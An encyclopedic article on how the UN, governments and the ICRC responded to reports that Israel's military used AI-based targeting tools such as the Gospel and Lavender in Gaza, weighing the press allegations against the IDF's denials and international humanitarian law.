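# International official reactions to Israel's military use of AI in Gaza

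## What was reported, what Israel answered and which rules apply

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli military used software, some of it based on artificial intelligence (AI), to help decide whom and what to bomb. Israeli journalists described the main systems in two investigations, one in November 2023 and one in April 2024, and Israel disputed much of what they wrote. Responses came from the UN Secretary-General, UN human rights bodies, governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral body with a mandate from states to protect victims of war. Almost all of these responses rely on the same press reports, so their weight depends a good deal on what the reports claim and how well each claim is supported.

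### The Gospel and Lavender

Both investigations came from +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, and its sister publication Local Call. They concern the campaign Israel began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240 in southern Israel on 7 October 2023.

*‘A mass assassination factory’*, published by +972 Magazine in November 2023, cites seven unnamed current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets almost automatically and much faster than analysts could before. The targets fell into four groups: ordinary military targets (such as rocket launchers), tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets were high-rises and public buildings, which the sources said the military struck so that shocked civilians would put pressure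 on Hamas. According to the military's own figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets. Several sources also said the military keeps files on most potential targets in Gaza, with an estimate of how many civilians an attack on each would kill.

The Israeli military said it was using the Gospel, an AI system, to find targets quickly and to reduce civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

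+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) revealed Lavender, targeting software that marks people, on 3 April 2024. The report drew statements from UN Secretary-General António Guterres and a group of UN experts the same month. Six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the software explained why the military wanted such a tool. They said that in earlier wars it had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long check of each case. After 7 October, they said, it extended home bombings to every member of Hamas's military wing, tens of thousands of people, many of whom it had never tracked.

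The officers said Lavender used data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to find features they shared, then rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. After that, the sources said, officers could adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, enough to make sure the target was a man.

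Another tool, Where's Daddy?, signalled when a marked person had entered the family home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night. For junior militants, it usually used unguided bombs. One source said the military accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and another put the limit at 15. On several occasions, the military approved more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander.

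### How firm the figures are

Officials later repeated four of these figures, which are not equally well supported. Four of the six officers gave the total of 37,000 people marked, which one of them called a peak. The number depended on the threshold, and a lower threshold added police officers and civil defence workers. The 20 seconds is one officer's account of his own routine. The 10 percent error rate comes from an internal check that outsiders know about only through the sources. The sources gave two different limits on civilian deaths, and one source recalled the limit dropping to five for a while before rising again.

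The reported figures alarmed people because they imply many errors and little review. As a rough illustration, a 10 percent error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. At twenty seconds per name, ten officers could review the whole list in about 206 hours of combined work, or less than three working days. If the hand-checked sample held 300 names, sampling error alone would allow a true error rate of roughly 7 to 13 percent, or about 2,500 to 5,000 people. The officers also said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, which would probably have raised the error rate.

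The military also did not attack everyone it marked. It still had to locate the person, estimate the civilian harm and assign a bomb. One officer said that if a strike did not go ahead, another 36,000 targets were waiting. So 3,700 is not a death toll or an estimate of one. Errors could also arise at later steps. People in Gaza often passed their phones to relatives, so the military could have the right name but locate the wrong man.

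The officers' dates are hard to reconcile. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save munitions. Yet approval to rely on Lavender's lists came about two weeks in, and another source said the full list went into the tracking tools only some weeks later. The officers may have seen different parts of the operation, but their accounts leave it unclear how long the reported practice lasted at full scale.

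### Israel's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claim. +972 had shared its material with the Guardian, and in a written reply to the newspaper the IDF said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or that tries to predict who is one. It said the "system" in the Guardian's questions was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. According to the IDF, analysts had to examine every proposed target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions.

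Much of the IDF's reply concerned the strikes themselves. The IDF said that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians and uses those civilians as human shields, while the IDF strikes only military targets and operatives and investigates exceptional incidents. It said that it considers any member of an organised armed group a lawful target and that this policy had not changed during the war. It said its procedures require commanders to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each target individually, using the information they have beforehand, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. It described unguided bombs as standard weaponry in developed militaries, said its aircraft calculate the release point to keep them precise, and added that most of the munitions it used were guided. It also said it considers nearby civilians when choosing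 munitions and reviewing targets. It rejected outright the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

In June, the IDF (2024) published a longer account of its current position, last updated on 19 October 2026. The account names both tools. It says the Gospel, in operational use since 2021, combines datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to look into, and describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that connects data points about members of armed groups. According to the IDF, an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF calls it "completely false" that the tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike targets unlawfully.

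The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, and the officers describe what they did. A unit can have a rule requiring an independent examination of each target and still routinely spend only 20 seconds on it. The officers also did not claim that software launched strikes by itself, so denying autonomy does not answer their main allegation that people had largely stopped checking. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) pointed out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

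The officers and the IDF contradict each other on two points, though. The officers described a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for each junior militant, while the IDF says it does not assess acceptable civilian deaths by category of militant. The officers also said that Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants, while the IDF says none of its AI does this.

Some evidence on the ratings comes from an Israeli officer who spoke on the record. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. The tool used positive unlabelled learning, in which developers give an algorithm a set of people the military already suspects and a much larger set of people whose status is unknown, and the algorithm searches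 the larger set for people who share traits with the suspects. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology, though this is an inference. The presentation is still hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial unless the military had dropped the tool by 2024.

### What later reporting added

Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, though it could not confirm the technical details. It examined another tool that tracks mobile phones to estimate how many people have left each of 620 blocks of Gaza. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used any of these tools, or how far analysts combined them with other intelligence. In a later Washington Post report, carried by the NZ Herald, an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on any recommendation.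 The IDF told the Post that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

The largest body of new testimony came in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 anonymous soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. One interviewee says that 20 civilian deaths "became a benchmark", as The National (2026) reported, and recalls approval for up to 500 in an attack on one target. Another, who helped develop Lavender, admits to feeling uncomfortable. This supports the earlier figure of 20, but perhaps less than it seems to, because the directors had already used some of the testimony in reports for +972 and the Guardian, so the film may partly repeat the same witnesses.

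In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, published in +972 on 30 November, Ben Daniel (2026) shifted attention from errors to the number of targets attacked. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that when officers can approve targets in seconds, a human signature on each strike reveals little about who is dying or why. The piece is an opinionated analysis, but its argument does not depend on the 10 percent figure being right.

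No outsider has been able to inspect the software or its records. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded in mid-2024 that nobody could fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. The error rate, the usual length of a review and the number of marked people the military attacked remain unconfirmed.

### Three duties in an attack

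International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks and has no special rule for targeting software. Three of those duties recur throughout the official reactions.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, and to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Lavender's rating bears on this presumption because it is used as evidence that someone belongs to an armed group. Human Rights Watch objects that such a rating reverses the presumption, since the software scores the whole population for suspicion on grounds such as social connections or frequent changes of phone. The law sets no permitted error rate, so a figure of 10 percent does not settle whether the practice was lawful. Much depends on what the officer did with the rating.

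Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A commander has to weigh the two before the strike, and software can supply information about both. Lavender's label suggests the target's military value, and according to the officers, another program estimated, often inaccurately, how many people were in the house. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 deaths would eliminate this weighing, so the IDF's defence depends heavily on its insistence that it makes individual assessments.

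Precautions in attack include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off a strike that turns out to be wrong. A 20-second check bears on verification, while Where's Daddy? affects timing because it directs the strike to the hour when the family is likely to be home. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that IHL does not forbid an attack on a lawful target at home, but all the other requirements still apply there. Human Rights Watch concludes that Israeli forces violated the laws of war if they acted on the tools' output without sufficient scrutiny and civilians came to harm.

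### Why Lavender is not an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides whether to attack. Lavender, as reported, is a decision support system. It rates a person, an officer accepts or rejects the name, and other people approve and carry out the strike. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons, classifies all the Israeli tools it examined as data processing systems.

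Even on the worst account of what happened, the systems count as decision support rather than autonomous weapons. The senior officer who described his 20-second checks said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", but he could still have refused, and no bomb would have fallen without someone's approval. Human Rights Watch still sees problems similar to those of autonomous weapons, because users cannot trace how the algorithm reached its result and tend to trust it too much. The ICRC also sees a risk of excessive trust in decision support systems. The distinction matters diplomatically because the UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) deal with autonomous weapons.

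### Reading the official records

If ten bodies condemn a practice after reading the same article, their statements are not independent evidence that the practice occurred. An official text may still show what its author thinks the law requires, or what a government is willing to say publicly. How much it shows depends on whom the author represents.

| Record | Whom it speaks for | Whom it binds |
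|---|---|---|
| Personal statement | The person who makes it. The Secretary-General speaks as head of the UN's staff, without a vote of the member states. A special rapporteur, an unpaid expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints, does not speak for the UN as a whole. | Nobody |
| Voted resolution of the Human Rights Council | The states that voted for it, among the Council's 47 elected members. They may support the text as a whole while disliking parts of it. | Nobody in law, though supporters of a cause can cite it later |
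| Parliamentary answer | The government of the day, on the question that a member of parliament put to it | No other state; the minister answers to parliament for its accuracy |
| Negotiating paper | The state or group of states that submitted it, or the chair who drafted it | Nobody, unless states later adopt its wording in a treaty |

The ICRC fits none of these rows and speaks on its own behalf. States and courts take its reading of IHL seriously because of its mandate, but they are free to disagree. It also raises many of its concerns about particular wars confidentially with the parties, so its public silence about a named system is weak evidence of what it thinks.

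## Statements and votes in the UN, April 2024 and after

On 5 April 2024, two days after the Lavender report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Human Rights Council both criticised the military use of AI in connection with Gaza. Guterres was probably responding to the report, but the Council's wording predated it.

### Four sentences from the Secretary-General

In *Secretary-General's press encounter on Gaza*, António Guterres (2024) said he was "deeply troubled by reports" that Israel's bombing campaign used AI to identify targets, particularly in crowded residential areas, and that many civilians had been killed or injured as a result. He was speaking to reporters to mark six months of war. Four sentences of his remarks dealt with AI, while most concerned famine, blocked aid and the killing of seven World Central Kitchen workers that week.

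Guterres named no system or news outlet, and he offered no evidence of his own for the two claims he attributed to "reports". Hardly anyone disputed that Israel used an AI system to find targets, since it had already acknowledged doing so. The link to civilian casualties was contested, because the military said the same system helped to reduce them.

He then said that nobody should delegate any part of a life-and-death decision affecting whole families to algorithms. Taken strictly, this principle would rule out decision support altogether, because a program that suggests a name or estimates how many people are still inside a building contributes part of a decision to kill. IHL has no such rule, and if a program really did improve the estimate of who was in a house, the duty of precaution would favour using it. States have not collectively taken the strict view either. The *UNGA Resolution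 on AI in the military domain* refers to responsible military AI "used in compliance with international law", which makes sense only if some military uses are lawful.

A narrower reading depends on the word "delegated". An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has arguably delegated the decision, but one who weighs a program's output against other intelligence has not. Read this way, the principle is close to existing law. It would prohibit the practice that the Israeli officers described but not the procedure that the IDF describes. Whether Israel violated the principle would then depend on which account is true, which Guterres could not know.

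Finally, he charged that AI was helping to wage war "on an industrial level, blurring accountability". Legally, the commander who approves a strike is responsible for it whether the name came from an analyst or a program. But if an officer accepted a program's score without seeing the intelligence behind it, an investigator may struggle to establish what that officer knew. Software can also leave logs, which might make a decision easier to reconstruct than one made over the phone, but only if the military keeps them and lets someone examine them.

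Guterres's remark most relevant to the Lavender dispute came later in the same appearance, when he was discussing the World Central Kitchen deaths, not AI. He said the essential problem was less who made the mistakes than "the military strategy and procedures in place" that let mistakes multiply, and he called for independent investigations. If the officers' accounts are right, the same could be true of Lavender, because people chose the score threshold, the time allowed for a check and the number of civilian deaths they would accept.

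### What the Human Rights Council condemned

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 55/28, *Human rights situation in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem*, that day by 28 votes to 6, with 13 abstentions. It was the Council's first action on Gaza since the war began. Half of one operative paragraph concerns AI, out of more than 40 on subjects from the occupation and arms sales to water and prisoners.

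In that paragraph the Council condemned the use of explosive weapons with wide-area effects "by Israel in populated areas ...", and then "the use of artificial intelligence to aid military decision-making that may contribute to" international crimes. The words "by Israel" apply only to the explosive weapons, and the AI clause names no user, place or system. The resolution's subject makes clear that the sponsors had Israel in mind, but a government that voted for this wording did not assert that Israel had used AI to commit crimes. UN News' *Gaza* also described AI use in conflict generally when it summarised the clause, without naming Israel in that sentence.

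The word "may" narrows the commitment further. The sentence condemns AI that might contribute to crimes, but it does not cover other military uses and contains no finding that a crime took place. Israel could accept it as a general proposition and reply that its own tools do not contribute to crimes. But "to aid military decision-making" fairly describes decision support, so the sponsors had identified the right category of technology, which some later UN statements did not do.

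The draft tabled at the UN Human Rights Council, dated 26 March 2024, already contains the AI clause word for word. +972 published its report on Lavender eight days later, so the clause was not a late oral revision made in response. The November 2023 reporting on the Gospel more likely inspired it, though the draft cites no source for the clause.

Much of the rest of the text changed between the draft and the vote. The sponsors dropped a condemnation of Israeli actions that "may amount to ethnic cleansing" and cut the word "illegal" from their demand that Israel lift its blockade of Gaza. They replaced a reference to "possible genocide" with one to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which in January had ordered Israel to take measures to protect Palestinians under the Genocide Convention. Scannella (2024), in *Human Rights Council calls for an end to arms transfers to Israel*, a report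 for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, describes stronger language on arms in an even earlier version, which declared that weapons transfers for use against civilians in Gaza would probably violate international law. The European Union asked the sponsors to delete that passage.

None of this changed the AI clause. Delegations may have agreed with it, or may have thought it too mild to contest. Outsiders noticed other parts of the text. A news report from before the vote, *UN rights council to consider call for Israel arms embargo*, quotes the wording on ethnic cleansing and the blockade but doesn't mention AI.

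### What the delegations argued about

Nobody mentioned AI or the clause in the debate either, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 56th meeting* (2024), which includes speeches by supporters, opponents and abstainers. Pakistan introduced the draft on behalf of almost all members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and spoke of arms transfers, starvation and indiscriminate bombing in densely populated areas.

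Five of the six states that voted no explained themselves:

| State | Reasons it gave for voting no |
|---|---|
| United States | No specific condemnation of Hamas for 7 October; no distinction between hostages and detainees; conclusions about the war without sufficient evidence |
| Germany | Hamas not named; Israel's right to self-defence denied; allegations of starvation and deliberate targeting of civilians prejudged |
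| Bulgaria | No explicit condemnation of the 7 October attacks; too weak a call for the release of hostages |
| Argentina | No explicit mention of Hamas or of the terrorist nature of its actions |
| Paraguay | No mention of the 7 October terrorist attacks; the hostages passed over too lightly |

Malawi, the sixth, gave no explanation. Some of these objections are slightly stronger than the text warrants, because the Council condemned the targeting of civilians "including on 7 October 2023" and demanded the release of the hostages. However, it never named Hamas, and that omission was raised repeatedly.

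Three of the abstainers also gave reasons. France objected to any mention of genocide without a finding by a competent court, and to the lack of a strong condemnation of Hamas. Japan had voted for every earlier version of the resolution but thought this text might prejudice matters pending before the ICJ. The Netherlands had reservations about the passages on self-defence and military equipment, and about language that prejudged judicial investigations.

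Israel is not a member of the Council but spoke as a state concerned. Its ambassador, Meirav Eilon Shahar, said the resolution would deny Israel the right to protect its people, stop states from selling it arms while leaving them free to arm Hamas, and equate hostages with imprisoned terrorists. She called on members to vote no. She did not discuss AI either, so Israel did not respond to the clause during the debate.

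The Council voted once on the whole text, and the stated reasons concerned Hamas, genocide, self-defence and weapons sales, so the 28 votes in favour and six against are not a count of critics and defenders of Israel's targeting software. Of the nine EU members on the Council, Belgium, Finland and Luxembourg voted in favour, Bulgaria and Germany voted against, and the other four abstained. This split probably reflects their policies on Israel much more than any disagreement about algorithms.

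The supporters' silence on the AI wording is weak evidence that they didn't object to it. Luxembourg voted yes but dissociated itself from the paragraph on arms transfers, and Finland voted yes with a reservation about self-defence. A supporter that disliked the AI wording could have recorded its objection just as easily, and none did. The same inference doesn't work for the opponents. According to a transcript from UN Geneva, the American delegate called the problems with the draft "too many to name in full", and her complaint about conclusions without evidence could easily have covered the AI clause.

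### Five experts and a condition

The most detailed UN reaction was a statement that the United Nations released in Geneva on 15 April, in which five special rapporteurs deplored Israel's "purported use" of AI. The rapporteurs, who speak only for themselves, were Balakrishnan Rajagopal (housing), Francesca Albanese (the occupied Palestinian territory), Reem Alsalem (violence against women and girls), Michael Fakhri (food) and Paula Gaviria Betancur (internally displaced people). Unlike Guterres and the Council, they named the Gospel, Where's Daddy? and Lavender. They also addressed the reported practices of striking family homes at night, using unguided bombs and bombing "power targets" to shock the population.

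The experts' central sentence on AI begins "If proven true". They wrote that if the military had used these systems and had also lowered the care its people took to avoid civilian harm, that would help explain the scale of death and destruction in Gaza. By then the IDF had acknowledged the Gospel and described Lavender as a database, which partly settled whether it had used the systems. The officers and the IDF still disagree about how much care people took.

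The next sentence in the statement is much less guarded. The experts said that more than 15,000 deaths, "almost half of all civilian deaths so far", occurred in the first six weeks of the war, when the military seemed to have relied largely on AI to select targets. They gave no source. Fortune (2024) had already reported on 4 April, in coverage of Lavender, that nearly 15,000 Palestinians died in the first six weeks. The claim of heavy reliance on AI also resembles +972's text, excerpted in Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, in which sources recall that the army "almost completely relied on Lavender" in the first weeks.

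Elsewhere, the statement gives a total of over 33,000 people killed, and 15,000 is about 45 percent of that, so "almost half of all civilian deaths" seems to count everyone who died as a civilian, including fighters. The larger problem is that the 15,000 is a count of deaths during a period, which does not show how many of those people would have lived if analysts had chosen the targets by hand. By the officers' account, the military approved Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, and Lavender does not select power targets, which made up much of the early bombing.

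The experts' gravest accusation was that the systematic destruction of housing and infrastructure was a crime against humanity and a "domicide", a term for the mass destruction of homes. They attached no condition to this accusation, and it doesn't depend on the use of AI. They cited damage to 60 to 70 percent of all homes in Gaza, and up to 84 percent in the north. Domicide is not a separate crime in the statute of the International Criminal Court, so a prosecutor would have to bring the charge under another heading. The case would then depend more on who ordered the destruction, and why, than on which program had suggested the buildings as targets.

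Readers could easily miss which parts of the statement were conditional. UN News wrote of "alleged use" in its report, but its headline was "rights experts condemn AI role in destruction by Israeli military".

Ben Saul, the special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, did not sign but responded to the Lavender report separately on social media. He focused on the reported willingness to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative. "If true", Saul wrote, many Israeli strikes "would constitute the war crimes of launching disproportionate attacks", as quoted in The Business Standard's *Israel accused of ‘AI-assisted genocide’ in Gaza*.

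This is a narrower claim than the experts' and, I think it is fair to say, a sturdier one.

Saul's conclusion does not depend on how the software worked, because a fixed allowance would be just as unlawful if a clerk applied it from a paper list. The military advantage of killing one junior fighter is small, so 15 or 20 expected civilian deaths would be very hard to justify. Saul was right to write "many" strikes rather than all, because the allowance is a maximum and the legal test is the harm the attacker expected from each attack. His "if" matters here too, because the IDF denies that it sets acceptable civilian deaths by category of militant.

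### The same clause in 2025 and 2026

The UN Human Rights Council repeated the AI clause in resolution 58/2 in April 2025 and again in resolution 61/4 in March 2026. Apart from a hyphen and the word "Strip" after "Gaza", the paragraph stayed the same. By then the Lavender report, the IDF's longer account of its tools and much other reporting had appeared, but the sponsors did not name a system, add "by Israel" to the second half or replace "may contribute" with firmer wording.

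| Resolution | Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Report on arms transfers due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/28 | 5 April 2024 | 28 | 6 | 13 | 59th session |
| 58/2 | 2 April 2025 | 27 | 4 | 16 | 61st session |
| 61/4 | 27 March 2026 | 24 | 4 | 19 | 67th session |

Most of the apparent decline in support between 2024 and 2026 comes from the yearly change in the Council's membership. Of the 22 states that voted in both years, 20 voted the same way each time. Burundi moved from yes to abstention, and Malawi from no to abstention.

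The last column concerns the one request in these resolutions that might produce new evidence on technology. In 2024 the Council asked its Commission of Inquiry, a standing investigation into the occupied territory and Israel, to report on transfers of arms, components and "dual use items" to Israel. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses, and the term could cover some software and computing equipment. The Council has now postponed the report twice, and it is due at the 67th session, which falls in early 2028 on the Council's usual calendar. The Council did not ask the Commission or anyone else to examine the targeting systems.

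An investigator would have had trouble doing so anyway. All three resolutions demand that Israel give the Commission and the special rapporteurs immediate access, and criticize its persistent refusal to cooperate with them. This partly explains why Guterres, the five experts and Saul all relied on press reports.

### Türk and the shift to autonomous weapons

In a speech to the Human Rights Council on 15 June 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, described a global shift in how armies wage war and listed Gaza among the places where drones were causing terrible suffering (Türk, 2026, *HRC 62*). He then said that the UN had warned against lethal autonomous weapons for years, and added, "This reality is now upon us."

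Türk wanted states to update the law so that it requires human control and ensures accountability. The headline of Space War's *Robot weapons must not become ‘licence for atrocity crimes’* came from the same passage. But Türk did not identify any autonomous weapon in Gaza, and a remotely piloted drone is not autonomous. Neither the passage on Gaza nor the one on weapons dealt with Lavender, the Gospel or other software that recommends targets.

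The legal requirement of human control that Türk proposed would forbid weapons that pick and attack their own targets. It would do little to stop an officer who controls a strike from approving it in 20 seconds, unless it also specified how much checking counts as control.

In the same speech, Türk said his office had recorded more than 1,000 civilian deaths from drone strikes in Sudan between January and May 2026. He gave no comparable count for AI targeting in Gaza.

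## What governments and the Red Cross said when asked

Government spokespeople and ministers had less control over when and how they spoke about AI than Guterres, the Human Rights Council and the five experts, because they were answering questions from journalists and members of parliament, who sometimes named Lavender. The American, British and Irish governments all answered such questions in April 2024. None condemned or defended the reported practice, or said whether it would be lawful.

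### The American review

On 4 April, the day after +972 published its report on Lavender, a reporter asked John Kirby, the White House's national security spokesman, whether he knew of the program, with its "20 seconds of human supervision". The reporter also asked whether the White House believed AI could be used in this way. Kirby said, "I'm not aware of it," and promised to get back to the reporter (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2024).

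Kirby told CNN the same day that the United States was looking into the report and had not verified it, according to Al Arabiya's *US looking into report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets*. The two answers don't necessarily conflict, because the interview probably came after the briefing. Kirby discussed news in the interview that Israel would open the Erez crossing into Gaza, while at the briefing he was still waiting for announcements like this.

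The reporter tried again on 5 April and asked whether Washington would request an investigation into the IDF's use of AI. "We're still looking at that — that report," Kirby said, according to the White House transcript. He then moved on to a question about hostages without saying whether the administration would ask for an investigation.

Most of that briefing dealt with the Israeli strike on the World Central Kitchen workers. Kirby said the administration had expected Israel to investigate the strike thoroughly and publish the result, and was now reviewing the findings. So the White House was willing to press Israel publicly to explain a targeting failure, though it is easier to demand an inquiry into one strike, in which an American citizen died, than into software that may have contributed to thousands. Kirby also ruled out putting Americans in the "decision-making loop" for Israeli operations,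 because Israel was a sovereign country. He was answering a question about the safety of aid workers and civilians, but without such access American officials would have had to rely largely on Israel's account of how its officers used Lavender.

On 8 April, a reporter mentioned Guterres's concern about AI targeting and asked the State Department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, only whether he was aware of "that report". "I've seen the reports. I don't have any further information on it," Miller replied, according to Rev's *Department of State Daily Press Briefing 4/08/24* (2024). Later in the briefing, he said that the department had several assessments under way of whether Israel had violated IHL and had not concluded that it had. He didn't say whether any of these assessments covered targeting software.

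No result of the American review has come to light. The administration may have finished it and kept it classified, or simply stopped looking.

Two Democratic senators, Peter Welch and Richard Durbin, asked more careful questions in a letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken on 19 September 2024. In *Letter from Senators Welch and Durbin on the Use of AI* (2024), they wrote that the war between Israel and Hamas exemplified the growing use of AI in targeting, citing another article in +972 Magazine. They also noted that 45 countries, but not Israel, had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, a set of non-binding commitments.

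The senators asked Blinken how much of any added risk to civilians came from the technology itself, how much from its unreliability and how much from a lack of clear rules for using it. That distinction is central to the Lavender dispute, because the officers blamed the rules for checking names at least as much as the software. But none of the numbered questions mentioned Israel, so the department could have answered them all without discussing Gaza. The senators asked for a reply by 21 October 2024, unclassified as far as possible, but no public reply has come to light.

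### London and Dublin

British ministers answered three questions on the subject. David Rutley, a Foreign Office minister, answered one in writing in December 2023, and Andrew Mitchell, the deputy foreign secretary, answered another in writing in April 2024. A minister answered the other in the House of Commons, as recorded in *Humanitarian Situation in Gaza* (2024). The text of all three answers is on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

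| Date of answer | Question | Answer | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2023 | Has the minister discussed reports of Israel's use of AI to identify targets with his Israeli counterpart? | Rutley: the prime minister and foreign secretary have met senior Israelis and stressed IHL and the need to minimise civilian casualties. The government does not comment on military intelligence matters. | Whether anyone raised AI |
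| 17 April 2024 | What discussions has the minister had with the Ministry of Defence about AI in combat, error rates and the humanitarian impact? | Rutley: too many civilians have died, and Britain tells Israel to take greater care to limit its operations to military targets. | Whether the two ministries had discussed AI at all |
| 30 April 2024 | Has the deputy foreign secretary discussed the alleged use of AI software in Gaza with his Israeli counterpart? | Mitchell: ministers and officials regularly raise "a range of issues related to the conflict". | Whether AI was one of those issues |

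Only the December answer gave a reason for saying so little, which was the policy on intelligence. That reason did not quite fit the question, which was whether a conversation had taken place, not what British intelligence knew. Israel had also already said publicly that it used the Gospel to find targets. Even a yes might have hinted at what Britain knew, but neither minister repeated the policy in April, when the questions were just as close to the subject.

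Anum Qaisar, a Scottish National Party MP, asked the 17 April question and was the only one of the three questioners to name Lavender. She called it "machine decision making over human decision making", which overstates what the Israeli officers had described, since a person still approved each name. Rutley answered only the last part of her question, about the harm to people on the ground. He did not mention AI, correct her description or repeat Israel's denial.

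Earlier in the same debate, Rutley had said that Britain's concerns about humanitarian access did not undermine its judgement that Israel was "committed to complying with IHL in general". The reports about Lavender were relevant to that judgement, but Rutley did not indicate whether the government had considered them.

On 16 April, the Irish government addressed both Gaza and military AI in the Dáil, the lower house of the Oireachtas (Ireland's parliament), but did not connect the two. According to the Oireachtas, the government first said that Israel must protect civilians in Gaza under international humanitarian law. It then listed the international initiatives on military AI that Ireland had joined, including a Dutch-hosted summit in 2023 and the American declaration, which Ireland endorsed that November. Ireland's position in those forums was that "unconstrained" use of AI, and the resulting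 loss of human control over force, would create unacceptable risks to civilians.

This position is more substantive than anything Kirby, Miller or the British ministers offered, but Israel could agree with it, because the IDF says its procedures constrain the tools and keep people in control. The Irish government also warned about "an autonomous approach to the application of force", a phrase that fits an autonomous weapon better than it fits Lavender.

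### Why the ICRC names no system

The ICRC has published more about decision support systems than any of these governments has said, but it has not publicly applied any of it to Israel. Neither its main 2025 paper on military AI nor its *Frequently asked questions* page names Israel, Lavender, the Gospel or Where's Daddy?, and no other public ICRC statement is known to name the systems.

In June 2025 the ICRC ran a booth at a military AI conference in Washington, where protesters interrupted speeches over the harm to civilians in Gaza. Even so, Combs's *Red Cross booth at AI defence conference offers stark reminder* quotes only general remarks from Jonathan Horowitz, the ICRC's legal adviser there. He said that new technology doesn't free anyone from the existing rules, and that AI could help armies learn where hospitals are and avoid them.

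The ICRC works this way deliberately, as it explained after The New Yorker published excerpts from its confidential correspondence, which the magazine said it had obtained from a former US official. "The ICRC is not a public advocacy organization," the ICRC wrote. It speaks directly to the warring parties about their obligations, and in confidence to states with influence over them, rather than applying public pressure as other groups do. In this war it speaks to both Israel and Hamas. It said that helping hostages and detainees return home, delivering aid and encouraging respect for the law all "require continuous engagement with authorities".

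The ICRC may therefore have raised Lavender with Israel, or with Washington, without telling anyone else, or it may never have done so.

### What the ICRC wants from decision support systems

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, sets out its most detailed public position. The UN General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, and the ICRC sent 16 preliminary recommendations on decision support systems and its legal reasoning.

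The ICRC says international humanitarian law binds people. A program can sort data or estimate how many civilians are in a building, but the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. This doesn't forbid using the software. The ICRC notes that states already use many such tools, and that commanders in some armed forces use computerised estimates of civilian casualties as one source of information when assessing proportionality.

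The ICRC's main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it. It says that stress makes this worse. It calls an officer who launches an attack solely on a program's recommendation a "human rubber stamp". It therefore wants users to check each output against all other reasonably available intelligence. It also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing a process down to give people time to think. Slowing down would remove some of these systems' military appeal, much of which is their speed.

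In the same submission, however, the ICRC says well-designed tools could reduce civilian harm by tracking where civilians are, alerting forces to their presence, recognising protective emblems such as the red cross or helping a commander choose a less destructive weapon.

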